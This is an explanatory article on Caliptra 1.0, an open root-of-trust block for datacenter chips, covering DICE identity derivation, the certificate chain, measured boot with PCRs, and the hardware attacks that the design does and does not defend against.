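# Caliptra 1.0: how a chip proves its identity and reports which firmware it started

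## What Caliptra 1.0 is and how it differs from a separate security chip

Caliptra is an open design for a small security block that chip makers build into datacenter chips such as processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and network cards. Each of these is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines processors and other components on one chip. The Caliptra block gives the SoC a cryptographic identity, records the firmware and settings the SoC starts with, and provides signed reports of those records. Firmware is the low-level software that starts up a chip before any operating system runs. Altered firmware can read or change much of what runs above it, so cloud operators want evidence of which firmware each chip started. Version 1.0 of the Caliptra specification, from early 2024, defines how a chip produces that evidence.

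### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of boot

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, 384 bits in most of Caliptra's uses. The same data always give the same value, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that match it, so the hash can be used to identify the data. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a key. Certificates form chains. A buyer who trusts the chip maker's key can accept a chip's key that the maker has certified, and then a further key that the chip has certified.

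A measurement is a hash of code or settings, recorded before they take effect. Otherwise, malicious code could run first and record the hash of something harmless. An attestation is a signed report of measurements, and the verifier is the remote party that requests and judges it. Each stage of firmware measures the next, but nothing measures the component at the start of the chain. This component is the root of trust, and every later security check relies on it behaving correctly. In Caliptra, it consists of circuits and ROM, which is code that nobody can update after the chip is made.

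Under secure boot, a chip refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature from an authorized signer. Under measured boot, the chip records the code's hash before running it, and the verifier decides later whether the result is acceptable. If someone finds a serious flaw in a firmware version that the vendor has already signed, secure boot alone will keep accepting that version until someone revokes it. Measurement alone won't stop the flawed version from running either, but it shows the verifier that the machine is running it, and the verifier can then withhold customer data from that machine. Caliptra 1.0 applies both methods to its own firmware and usually only measures the firmware of the rest of the SoC. Slides by the project's engineers for Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, compare the block to a door that records who enters a room, regardless of the décor.

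### Origin and dates

In October 2022 the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open designs for datacenter hardware, announced version 0.5 of Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed. According to the announcement, roots of trust built into chips had inconsistent security properties, and separate roots of trust on the motherboard compensated for this. Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a machine processes it, strained this arrangement because it required each chip to prove its own state. On 13 December 2022 CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, announced that it would oversee the code, while the specification stayed with the Open Compute Project.

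The founders opened the 0.5 specification to public comment in October 2022, along with initial code, and released the code more fully in 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *Caliptra*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, dates the main repository to 7 February 2023, and the Hot Chips slides date the release of the hardware design and ROM to August. That year the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited code that was already public.

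Caliptra 1.0 dates from early 2024, though some accounts place it in 2023. In the revision table of the Open Compute Project's edition of the later 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) dates the initial release of 1.0 to March 2024. A roadmap in the project's slides, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), gives February 2024. Shah (2024), in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, reported the finished specification on 25 April. The 2023 date probably arose because companies used the version number before the release. Axiado, a maker of server security chips, was advertising its integration of "Caliptra 1.0" before October 2023.

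### An attacker on the wires

A discrete root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board. The most familiar example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores measurements and secrets and which Windows 11 requires. An integrated root of trust, such as Caliptra, sits inside the chip whose state it reports. The difference matters most when an attacker has physical access to the board.

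A server's processor may load its firmware from a flash memory chip over a serial connection called SPI. A discrete root reads the same memory and checks the firmware before it lets the processor start. An attacker in a warehouse or datacenter can place a small device, called an interposer, on the wires. The interposer passes on the genuine firmware when the discrete root reads the memory, then supplies an altered copy when the processor reads it a moment later, so the processor runs firmware that the root never checked. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the 1.0 specification, lists SPI interposers as one way a physical attacker "with reasonable skill" can bypass a discrete root's detection.

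A TPM has a similar weakness on a different set of wires. The processor measures its firmware and sends the hash across the board, and an interposer can replace that hash with the one a verifier expects. The TPM then puts a valid signature on a false report. An attacker who only listens to the wires may also capture a disk-encryption key as the TPM releases it.

Putting Caliptra inside the SoC removes those wires from the board. An attacker can still rewrite the flash memory, but when the SoC loads the altered firmware, code in its own ROM hashes it and passes the hash to Caliptra through connections inside the chip. To change the hash on the way, the attacker has to open the package and probe the chip, or disrupt its operation with precisely timed faults. Both take far more equipment and skill than clipping a device onto a bus. However, this protects against an interposer only if the SoC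 runs the same copy of the firmware that it hashed. If it reads the flash memory once to measure the firmware and again to run it, the interposer can supply genuine firmware for the first read and altered firmware for the second.

Caliptra also has to trust what it receives from the SoC. CHIPS Alliance's table of assets and threats includes manipulation in transit and false measurements from the SoC itself as attacks on boot measurements, but lists no mitigation for either.

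Encryption is another way to protect an exposed bus. Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft announced Project Kirkland, a collaboration with Google, Infineon and Intel, alongside Caliptra in October 2022. Kirkland changes only the firmware of the TPM and of the processor's root of trust. The TPM authenticates its caller, and secrets are cryptographically protected as they cross the bus, so an interposer can't impersonate the processor or read the secrets, though it can still cut the connection. The scheme also needs a key at the processor's end that an attacker can't copy, which an integrated root of trust can supply.

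A separate security chip still has advantages over Caliptra. It can hold a clean copy of the firmware and restore it when the main processor cannot start, and it can monitor several components, including those with no root of trust of their own. It can come from a different manufacturer, so that one design error or dishonest supplier does not compromise both chips. Its maker can design the whole chip to resist physical attack, whereas Caliptra uses the fuses and manufacturing process of the chip it is built into. A TPM can also store secrets and release them only under set conditions, which Caliptra 1.0 does not do directly.

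### A deliberately narrow job

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out three principles for firmware resilience in its guideline SP 800-193: protection, detection and recovery. Each principle has a corresponding root of trust, and one component may fill all the roles or several may share them. Caliptra 1.0 divides these roles as follows.

| Role | Task | Who performs it with Caliptra 1.0 |
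|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Record hashes of code and settings | Caliptra, with hashes that the SoC supplies for its own firmware |
| Identity | Tie reports to one particular chip | Caliptra |
| Detection | Find corrupted firmware or critical data | Caliptra for its own firmware; the SoC for the rest, with Caliptra's measurements to draw on |
| Update | Authenticate new firmware and changes to critical data | Another component, though Caliptra checks its own firmware |
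| Recovery | Restore working firmware after corruption | Another component |

CHIPS Alliance gives two reasons for leaving update and recovery out of Caliptra. First, a small specification is easier for competing companies to agree on and to fit into very different products. Second, moving these functions out of the block does not weaken security, because a physical attacker "can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities, no matter where implemented".

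That argument holds against a physical attacker, who can prevent any repair by desoldering the flash memory or cutting its power, whether the repair logic sits in the SoC or beside it. But most attackers never touch the board. An intruder who corrupts a server's firmware over the network cannot physically block the repair, so a working recovery mechanism can return the machine to service in minutes instead of leaving it to wait for a technician. The claim that nothing gets worse therefore holds only if the board has a competent component for update and recovery, which Caliptra 1.0 cannot ensure. When the signature check on Caliptra's own firmware fails, Caliptra notifies the SoC that recovery is necessary, and the platform must carry it out.

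CHIPS Alliance expects an external root, such as a discrete chip on the board, to handle update and recovery while Caliptra measures firmware from inside the processor. Caliptra can also strengthen a TPM. For example, a server's owner can store a disk key in the TPM that is released only if the processor proves it holds a certain Caliptra key. Caliptra derives that key partly from the recorded measurements, so a processor that started other firmware cannot produce it and the disk stays locked.

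One chip can perform both roles. Axiado's security chip contains Caliptra and a component called the Secure Vault, which handles update and recovery. Caliptra measures the vault's firmware.

### The hardware and the rule against changing it

Caliptra has its own processor, separate from those that run customers' software. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* identifies it as VeeR EL2, a simple 32-bit core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The processor starts from 48 KiB of ROM and has 128 KiB each of instruction and data memory. Dedicated engines compute hashes, signatures and the keyed hashes from which Caliptra derives new keys.

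Caliptra stores secret keys in a key vault. Firmware can tell an engine to use the key in a given slot but cannot read the key, so a firmware bug does not by itself expose it. The rest of the SoC communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, which is a 128 KiB buffer. A component locks the mailbox, writes a command and its data, and waits for the answer. Caliptra cannot start transactions on the SoC's other connections, which limits the damage it could do if compromised but also means it could not rewrite a corrupted flash memory, even if its firmware contained the code to do so. Caliptra should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip.

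CHIPS Alliance publishes the source code for Caliptra's firmware and for the hardware description that engineers use to generate its circuits. The specification calls for integrators to adopt this code unchanged. Shah wrote that chip makers can "adopt and modify it for free", and the Apache 2.0 licence does permit changes, but the specification discourages them for the sake of consistency, and the founding companies control who may use the Caliptra trademark. If integrators leave the code unchanged, researchers can examine it once and their findings apply to every chip that contains it. Buyers can't tell from an attestation whether a vendor changed the hardware design, because the measurements start with the first updatable firmware and don't cover the circuits or the ROM. For those, buyers depend on the vendor and on whoever has audited the product.

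### Which attacks the design considers

The Caliptra 1.0 threat model assumes that a physical attacker has unrestricted access to the chip's pins, connectors and ports. The attacker can vary the voltage, direct electromagnetic pulses at the package, or pour liquid nitrogen over it to try to make the processor skip a check. The attacker can also record power consumption and radiation to try to infer keys. Attacks that require removing the package lid are out of scope. For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance also assumes that the attacker already controls all updatable code in the SoC, including Caliptra's own firmware.

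A finished chip may not be protected against every attack in the threat model. The specification offers countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis as a "strong recommendation", and it leaves physical design countermeasures to the integrator. It is not quite consistent about invasive attacks. They are formally out of scope, yet the integrator must shield the fuses, the one-time-programmable bits that hold the chip's secret seed, well enough that reading them destroys the part. The integrator also provides the analog components, including the physical source of random numbers, and handles testing, initialization and certification. The specification does not cover security in the factory, where each chip receives its secret.

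Attacks by quantum computers are also out of scope for version 1.0. A vendor can require a second, quantum-resistant signature on Caliptra's firmware, but the certificates that carry the chip's identity rely on elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge.

### Later versions and the chips that use them

Four more versions have followed. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 1.1 speeds up signature operations in hardware and adds firmware commands. Version 1.2 adds, among other things, a way to check SoC firmware against a signed list of approved hashes. Neither version replaces the original 1.0 hardware, which can run firmware 1.2. The main document in the 1.2 documentation, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is still Revision 1.0. Version 2.0 needs new circuits, so a chip with 1.0 hardware cannot be upgraded past 1.2.

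Version 2.0, whose specification dates from July 2025, adds quantum-resistant signatures and an optional subsystem around the original core. The subsystem contains a second microcontroller for the chip maker's own firmware, and controllers for the fuses and the chip's life-cycle stages. It also takes on the update and recovery roles that 1.0 left to others. A manufacturer can still use the 2.0 core alone, in what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, and divide the work as in 1.0. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the version 2.1 hardware design in October 2025, which adds quantum-resistant key exchange and key management for self-encrypting drives.

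The evidence of Caliptra's adoption is mostly commitments. In the 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products. The industry uses this term for a feature that has a firm place in a planned chip generation. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early industry newsletter article, drew on conversations with engineers and predicted that Google and Microsoft would also require it from their suppliers. In April 2024, a Google engineer told Shah that the company was integrating Caliptra into its own designs and working with suppliers to include it in theirs. Shah expected the first chips to reach the market in 2026.

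None of these statements identifies a chip on sale with Caliptra inside. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) wrote of "broad adoption" in October 2025 but named no product. Participation has widened since 2024. Intel, which was not in the group that year, supplied speakers for the open-hardware sessions that CHIPS Alliance listed for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit. Axiado comes closest to a confirmed product. It planned a market launch for 2024 and has since reported a successful demonstration of its Caliptra implementation with servers based on two generations of AMD's EPYC processors. The demonstration shows working hardware, but not how many units, if any, customers have installed.

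## A new chip receives its identity

All chips of one model leave production with the same circuits and ROM. To tell them apart, Caliptra needs a random value that exists in only one chip, called the unique device secret (UDS). Caliptra derives all its identity keys from this secret. The method follows the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also developed the TPM standard.

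### In the factory

The factory writes the UDS seed, a 384-bit value, into the chip's fuses. The seed is an encrypted form of the UDS, and only the Caliptra hardware holds the obfuscation key that decrypts it. When the chip starts from a powered-off state (a cold boot), a hardware engine decrypts the seed and places the UDS in the key vault. ROM then makes the engine erase the obfuscation key and the working copy of the seed from its registers, and both stay erased until the next power cycle.

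How well this encryption protects the seed depends on where the obfuscation key comes from. A vendor can build the same key into every chip of a model or use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing variations. CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF because an attacker who cuts open one chip and extracts a shared key can decrypt the seed of any other chip whose fuse values they obtain. For this reason, CHIPS Alliance expects any secret shared by all chips of a model to become worthless within "a number of quarters".

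The chip now has a secret, but outsiders have no reason to trust keys derived from it. The factory puts the chip in its manufacturing state and asks for a certificate request through JTAG, a standard port for testing chips. ROM derives the permanent identity key pair, called IDevID, from the UDS. It writes a request that contains the public key, signs it with the private key and leaves it in the mailbox. Factory equipment collects the request and passes it to the vendor's certificate authority, which keeps its signing key in a tamper-resistant appliance. The authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the chip's serial number.

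The IDevID private key never leaves Caliptra. The chip does not store the key between boots, so ROM computes it again at every cold boot. Caliptra doesn't store the certificate either, so the SoC must produce it on request. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors keep only the authority's signature in fuses and put a certificate template in the firmware image. Caliptra's runtime firmware supplies the public key and helps the SoC reassemble the exact certificate the authority signed.

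### From one secret to several keys

DICE uses a keyed hash (HMAC) to make a key depend on the code that will use it. An HMAC combines a secret key with some data. The same key and data always give the same result, but nobody can compute the result without the key or work back from the result to the key. Google's profile of DICE, which settles details the standard leaves open, describes a simple implementation as one HMAC with the UDS as the key and attributes of the code that runs next as the data. The result is a compound device identifier (CDI), which serves as the secret for the next stage.

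Caliptra 1.0 repeats this operation down a chain. Simplified from CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification and the main specification, the steps are:

```
CDI_IDevID  = HMAC(UDS, label)
CDI_LDevID  = HMAC(CDI_IDevID, label + field entropy)
CDI_FMC     = HMAC(CDI_LDevID, label + measurement of FMC and settings)
CDI_runtime = HMAC(CDI_FMC, measurement of runtime firmware)

key pair of any stage = KeyGen(HMAC(CDI of that stage, label))
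```

The labels are fixed text that keeps results for different purposes separate. Field entropy is a random value that the chip's owner can add. KeyGen is a procedure that always generates the same key pair from the same input.

The first two CDIs contain no firmware measurement, so the IDevID key and the local identity key, LDevID, stay the same whatever firmware the chip starts. The next CDI includes a measurement of the first mutable code (FMC), which is the first stage that can be updated. This measurement also covers settings such as the chip's life-cycle stage, whether debugging is open, and the hashes of the vendor's and owner's firmware-signing keys. The resulting key, called an alias key, is specific to one chip running one version of the code under one set of settings.

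Suppose the vendor changes one bit of the FMC and signs the new version, because a production chip's ROM rejects unsigned code. About half of the 384 bits in the FMC's hash change. CDI_FMC, the FMC alias key, the runtime alias key and everything derived from them take unrelated values, even though the runtime firmware is identical. The IDevID and LDevID keys stay the same, so an observer can tell that the same chip is running different code. The new FMC cannot compute the old FMC alias key because that requires CDI_LDevID, which ROM overwrote with the new CDI_FMC before the FMC started.

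### Why firmware cannot read the keys

Firmware can use the keys in the key vault but cannot read them, because Caliptra's processor has no electrical path to the key entries. Hardware copies a key from its slot into a cryptographic engine and copies any new key back to the vault. Each slot has flags that determine which engines may use its contents, and firmware cannot change the flags once the key is in place. For example, a key flagged only for signing cannot go into the hash engine.

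ROM also erases each secret as soon as it has finished using it. It clears the UDS after computing CDI_IDevID, the IDevID private key after signing the LDevID certificate, and the LDevID private key after signing the FMC alias certificate. When the FMC starts, the vault contains only the FMC's own CDI and alias key, which the FMC does not pass to the runtime firmware. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes a similar precaution in phones, where ROM reads the UDS and then blocks access to it until the next boot.

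An attacker who controls the runtime firmware can use the firmware's alias key to sign false statements without learning the key. But the attacker cannot obtain an IDevID signature, or a new certificate that replaces the hash the FMC recorded for the runtime firmware.

An attacker could also try to recover a key by measuring the chip's power consumption. In tests for the 1.0 hardware specification, CHIPS Alliance found a statistical trace of the secret input to key generation after recording 150,000 power measurements. The trace came from a part of the hash circuit that lacked full protection, and CHIPS Alliance expected the same in HMAC operations. It called exploitation very unlikely and planned a fix for the next release. Recovering a key is much harder than detecting a trace, but the affected operations process the UDS. ROM performs these derivations only at cold boot, so an attacker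 needs a restart for each measurement. At one restart per second, 150,000 measurements would take less than two days, and someone holding the chip in a warehouse may well have that much time.

### The certificate chain

Each key in the chain signs a certificate for the next one.

| Certificate | Signer | What it states | Can it be renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor authority (one or more) | Vendor | The authority's key belongs to the vendor | Yes, by the vendor |
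| IDevID | Vendor authority | This permanent key belongs to the chip with this serial number | No |
| LDevID | IDevID key, in ROM | This local key belongs to the same chip | Yes, when the owner programs field entropy, at most twice |
| FMC alias | LDevID key, in ROM | The chip started this FMC with these settings | Yes, it changes with the FMC or the settings |
| Runtime alias | FMC alias key | The FMC started this runtime firmware | Yes, it changes with the runtime firmware or anything above it |
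| DPE | Runtime alias key | This key goes with these measurements of other parts of the chip | Yes, the runtime firmware issues new ones |

The DICE Protection Environment (DPE) is the interface that lets other parts of the SoC use keys Caliptra derives for them. To check an attestation, a verifier follows the certificate chain from the vendor's authority down to the DPE key that signed it.

The IDevID and LDevID certificates are valid until the last second of the year 9999, so in practice they don't expire. The alias certificates' validity dates come from the signed manifest that accompanies the firmware, and an owner's dates override the vendor's.

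An owner can also certify the IDevID, LDevID or FMC alias key with its own certificate authority and check attestations against that authority. A cloud operator can therefore stop depending on the vendor's signature after delivery. The operator has to build its own procedure for certifying the LDevID or FMC alias key, because Caliptra 1.0 produces no certificate request for either.

### When someone steals the secret before delivery

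An attacker who copies a chip's UDS somewhere between the factory and the customer can compute the IDevID private key on an ordinary computer. They can generate their own LDevID and alias keys, sign certificates for them, and claim that the chip runs any firmware they like. The vendor's certificate is genuine and matches the stolen key. The owner can't replace the IDevID because the UDS is permanent.

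Field entropy defends against this attack. The fuses have room for 32 bytes of it, in two 16-byte slots. When the chip arrives, the owner instructs the SoC to program one slot. The SoC should mix a value from the owner with the output of an on-chip random number generator and burn the result into the first free slot. After the next reset, Caliptra derives a new LDevID. The owner registers the LDevID public key and checks all the chip's later certificates against it.

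The attacker knows CDI_IDevID, but the next step of the derivation also uses the field entropy, which did not exist when they copied the UDS. They can guess a value, compute the resulting LDevID public key and compare it with the real one, but sixteen random bytes have 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to try.

During registration, the chip presents its new LDevID with a certificate signed by the IDevID key. The attacker, who holds the same IDevID key, can present a different LDevID with an equally valid certificate. The owner therefore needs further evidence that the LDevID comes from their own chip. CHIPS Alliance leaves the method to the owner and requires only that it withstand a remote attacker who intercepts the exchange. For example, a technician could connect the machine directly to the registration server on an isolated network. After registration, the owner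 should reject any other LDevID that the IDevID key certifies, unless the machine is registered again.

Even when the owner follows this procedure, the defence helps only verifiers who know which LDevID the owner registered. A cloud customer who accepts any chain that starts with the vendor's certificate will also accept the attacker's chain. CHIPS Alliance also notes that if a chip goes back into the supply chain after its owner has programmed it, for example for repair, an attacker who obtains its fuse data at that point gets the field entropy as well.

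Programming the slots is optional. If an owner leaves them blank, Caliptra derives LDevID from known values, and anyone with the UDS can derive it too. Buyers of used chips may find both slots already full, in which case they can still use the chip's identity but cannot renew it. CHIPS Alliance designed the feature mainly for buyers of new chips.

### Weaknesses that CHIPS Alliance acknowledges

CHIPS Alliance lists four properties of an ideal IDevID: outsiders cannot alter it, impersonate it, clone it to another chip or extract its private key. It acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone "does not fully address these properties".

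An attacker between the chip and the vendor's certificate authority can impersonate the chip by replacing its certificate request with one for their own key. The signature on a request proves that the sender holds the matching private key, but not that the key is inside a Caliptra block. If the authority signs the attacker's request, the attacker holds a software key certified as belonging to a Caliptra chip. The vendor could detect the swap by comparing the certificate with the IDevID public key that the finished chip reports, unless the attacker also controls that connection.

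When factory equipment writes the seeds, compromised or faulty equipment could clone an identity by writing the same seed to several chips that share an obfuscation key. Those chips would decrypt the seed to the same UDS and have the same IDevID. With a PUF, the same seed gives each chip a different UDS, which is another reason to prefer a PUF.

Revocation is also weak. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run an online service through which verifiers can check whether an IDevID certificate is still valid. No such general service exists for LDevID certificates, because each chip issues its own, though the opening of the specification presents revocation by standard means as a benefit of DICE identities. Owners have to either keep a list of the LDevID certificates they accept or revoke a certificate authority further up the chain. A list is more practical, because revoking the vendor's authority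 would also invalidate every other chip it certified.

### Opening a chip for debugging

Engineers sometimes need to stop Caliptra's processor and inspect its memory through JTAG. Anyone with that access could use the chip's keys, so the hardware removes the secrets before it opens the port. The SoC tells Caliptra which life-cycle stage the chip is in and whether debugging is locked. Caliptra 1.0 defines four combinations:

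| Life-cycle stage | Debugging | Secrets in use |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovisioned | Open | Debug values only; the fuses contain no identity secrets yet |
| Manufacturing | Locked | Real secrets; the factory can request the IDevID certificate |
| Production | Locked | Real secrets; normal operation |
| Production | Open | Debug values; the hardware has cleared the key vault |

The debug values are public, and by default the UDS becomes a simple repeated pattern. Keys that Caliptra derives from it do not match the certificate from the vendor's authority, so a chip in this state cannot prove its identity. If the SoC signals debug mode while Caliptra is running, the hardware immediately clears the secrets and alerts the firmware. The firmware then has them cleared again, in case a derivation was in progress and stored its result after the first clearing. The debug port opens only after a reset,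 and a production chip needs a cold boot to return to locked operation with its real secrets.

The settings also enter CDI_FMC and the FMC alias certificate, which carries a warning flag if the chip is unprovisioned, in manufacturing or open for debugging. A verifier can therefore reject a chip left in the wrong state. These protections depend on the SoC reporting its state correctly. CHIPS Alliance requires that Caliptra's secrets be cleared whenever the SoC enters a debug state, but the integrator wires up the signal that reports the state. The specification is also inconsistent about the signal's unused codes, calling undefined states insecure in one place and treating reserved codes as secure in another.

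At the end of a chip's life, the SoC must keep Caliptra switched off. Integrators who want certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, must also provide a way to destroy the seed and the field entropy. Fuses change only from zero to one, so the chip destroys these values by setting all their bits to one.

### Quantum computers and version 2.0

All identity keys in Caliptra 1.0 use ECDSA with the 384-bit curve P-384. Field entropy would not protect these keys from a quantum computer, because an attacker could calculate the private key directly from the LDevID public key, regardless of how Caliptra derived it. The 1.0 threat model excludes quantum attacks, with a note that this exclusion "will be removed soon".

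CHIPS Alliance (2025) removed it in the 2.0 specification. Version 2.0 also adds a second signature key at each stage, for the quantum-resistant scheme ML-DSA-87. According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for 2.0, ROM derives both keys from the same CDI and issues a certificate for each, so the chip has two parallel certificate chains. Version 2.0 also lengthens the UDS seed from 384 to 512 bits.

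Version 2.0 also addresses the certificate-request weakness. ROM uses a secret from the vendor to compute an HMAC and attaches it to the request, so an attacker without that secret cannot substitute their own request. To open a production chip for debugging, an engineer must sign a random challenge from the chip with authorized keys of both types.

The field entropy is still 32 bytes, but the 2.0 specification describes it as four 8-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another. If the slots are 8 bytes, an owner who fills only one adds 64 unknown bits instead of 128, and would have to fill two to match the protection of one 1.0 slot.

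With the new subsystem, Caliptra can optionally generate the UDS seed from its own random number generator and send it directly to the fuse controller, so outside equipment does not have to supply it. A manufacturer that uses the 2.0 core without the subsystem still supplies the seed as in 1.0.

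## A running chip proves which firmware it has started

The certificate chain lets a verifier trace a signed statement back to one chip. The chip also needs a complete record of its firmware to report on it, and that record has to begin before any updatable code runs.

### From power-on to running firmware

In the simplest startup order, the SoC loads Caliptra's firmware before any updatable firmware of its own. CHIPS Alliance specifies these steps:

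1. Power-on logic starts the SoC's ROM and Caliptra's ROM.
2. The SoC copies its fuse values into Caliptra's registers, and Caliptra's ROM derives the identity keys.
3. Caliptra's ROM signals that it is ready for firmware. The SoC's ROM waits for this signal, then writes Caliptra's firmware into the mailbox.
4. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware, measures the FMC and starts it. The FMC records the hash of the runtime firmware and starts that.
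5. The SoC's ROM fetches the first stage of the SoC's own firmware, hashes it, deposits the hash in Caliptra and only then runs the code.
6. Each SoC stage does the same for the next one.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*, a deposit contains the 384-bit hash, a four-byte label for the component and the firmware's security version number. It can also include context, such as a hash of the key used to authenticate the version number.

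Some SoCs need to run code of their own before they load Caliptra's firmware. During this time, Caliptra's ROM can record hashes that the SoC deposits, but it has room for only eight. A signed report that left out a ninth would look complete, so CHIPS Alliance requires attestation to stay off until the next cold boot, when the record starts empty. The ROM specification makes a ninth deposit a fatal error, which clears the key vault and leaves Caliptra without keys to sign with. If the SoC runs a ninth item without depositing its hash, Caliptra cannot detect it.

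The SoC can also send a command to turn attestation off, for example to continue booting for diagnosis after a fault. Caliptra then replaces its current CDI with zeros and derives a new key from them. Anything it signs with that key fails the certificate check, and only a cold boot restores the real keys.

### How Caliptra checks its own firmware

An attacker may have rewritten the flash memory, so Caliptra's ROM verifies any firmware image that arrives in the mailbox. The image contains the FMC, the runtime firmware and a manifest. The manifest holds public keys, signatures, a short header and a table with the hash and version number of each firmware stage.

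ROM first hashes all the vendor's public keys in the manifest and compares the result with a hash in the fuses, so 384 fuse bits are enough to authenticate 36 keys. ROM then checks that the fuses do not mark the selected key as revoked, and verifies the vendor's signature on the header. The header contains a hash of the table, and the table contains the hashes of the FMC and runtime firmware. ROM recomputes each hash, so one signature protects the whole image.

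The chip's owner can require a second signature. If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, ROM rejects any image that the owner hasn't signed, even if the vendor has. A cloud operator can use this to block vendor releases it hasn't approved. If those fuses are blank, an image can still carry an owner's key and signature. Caliptra keeps a record of that key until it loses power and requires the same key for later updates. With blank fuses, someone who can rewrite the flash memory could substitute their own owner key, but Caliptra puts the key's hash into the FMC alias certificate, so a verifier can see that the key is wrong.

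Another fuse setting makes ROM require the quantum-resistant signature as well as the usual ECDSA one. The quantum-resistant signature uses the Leighton-Micali scheme (LMS), which relies only on a hash function. An LMS signature takes up 1,620 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA. With the parameters CHIPS Alliance chose, each LMS key can sign at most 32,768 (2^15) images, and the vendor has 32 such keys.

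Caliptra compares the security version number of each firmware stage with a counter in the fuses to keep out old images that have known flaws but still carry a valid signature. If the counter for the runtime firmware is at 5, ROM refuses a validly signed image numbered 4 and accepts one numbered 5 or higher. If the vendor releases a fix numbered 5, an attacker can still put back the old image numbered 4 until someone raises the counter from 4 to 5.

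Raising the counter is permanent, and CHIPS Alliance expects vendors and owners to do it sparingly so they can still return to an earlier version after an ordinary bug. The specification calls for each counter to reach at least 64, but the FMC counter has only 32 fuse bits, which is too few if each step uses one bit. A vendor that handles rollback elsewhere can turn off the check with another fuse, and Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements.

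All these checks apply to Caliptra's own firmware. For most of the SoC's firmware, Caliptra just records a hash, and only the SoC can block the code from running. The SoC can have Caliptra verify an ECDSA signature on a piece of firmware, but the SoC's code controls what happens next.

### Registers that accumulate measurements

Caliptra has 32 platform configuration registers (PCRs) of 384 bits each, which all start at zero after a cold boot. Firmware cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It supplies a measurement, and the hardware joins this to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result. CHIPS Alliance defines this operation, called extending, as follows, where ‖ means joining two values end to end:

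```
new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)
```

Other measured-boot systems commonly use the same operation. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, which documents open-source startup firmware for Arm processors, explains that nobody can remove or overwrite a measurement if extending is the only way to change the register. But Caliptra's firmware can also reset a PCR to zero, unless an earlier stage has locked it. ROM therefore locks PCR0 and PCR1, and the FMC locks PCR2 and PCR3, before the runtime firmware starts.

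| Register | Type | Contents | Extended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Current | FMC and the settings ROM used | ROM |
| PCR1 | Cumulative | The same, since the last cold boot | ROM |
| PCR2 | Current | Runtime firmware and manifest | FMC |
| PCR3 | Cumulative | The same, since the last cold boot | FMC |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Set by the SoC | Measurements that the SoC chooses to add | Runtime firmware |
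| PCR31 | Cumulative | Measurements that the SoC deposits during boot and later | ROM and runtime firmware |

### Two chips that now run the same version

The cumulative registers exist because of hitless updates, which replace Caliptra's runtime firmware while the rest of the machine keeps running. The SoC sends the new image through the mailbox, and the running firmware resets only Caliptra's processor. ROM then repeats its checks on the image. If they succeed, the FMC clears PCR2, then extends both PCR2 and PCR3 with the new measurements. If they fail, Caliptra continues with the old firmware and reports an error.

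A hitless update cannot change the FMC. A new FMC would need a new alias key and a certificate signed by the LDevID key, which ROM erased during the cold boot. Keeping the LDevID key available for such updates would expose it to attack.

Suppose two chips booted with version A of the runtime firmware and now run version C. Chip 1 went directly from A to C. Chip 2 ran version B in between, and the vendor has since found a serious flaw in B. In the table below, H stands for SHA-384, 0 for a register full of zeros, and a, b and c for the hashes of the three versions.

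| Register | Chip 1: A to C | Chip 2: A to B to C |
|---|---|---|
| PCR2, current | H(0 ‖ c) | H(0 ‖ c) |
| PCR3, cumulative | H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ c) | H(H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c) |

PCR2 is identical on both chips, but PCR3 differs because chip 2 mixed in b before c. If the chips recorded only the version they booted with and the version they run now, both would report A and C, and the operator could not tell which machines had been exposed to B's flaw.

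This example omits the manifest measurement. In practice, the FMC extends both registers twice at each start, first with the hash of the runtime firmware and then with the hash of the manifest.

### How a verifier rules out version B

A verifier that wants to know whether a chip has run B since its last cold boot sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. Software on the SoC passes the nonce to Caliptra for signing and returns the evidence. CHIPS Alliance has the verifier examine it in this order:

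| Step | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificates for the LDevID key, from the vendor or the owner | The chip is one that the verifier trusts |
| 2 | FMC alias certificate | The FMC and settings match known good values |
| 3 | Runtime alias certificate | The chip is now running A or C |
| 4 | DPE certificate, which includes PCR3, and the event log | The log reproduces PCR3 and does not contain B |
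| 5 | Other measurements in the DPE certificate (optional) | The SoC's other components are acceptable |
| 6 | Nonce signed with the DPE key | The nonce is the one the verifier just sent |

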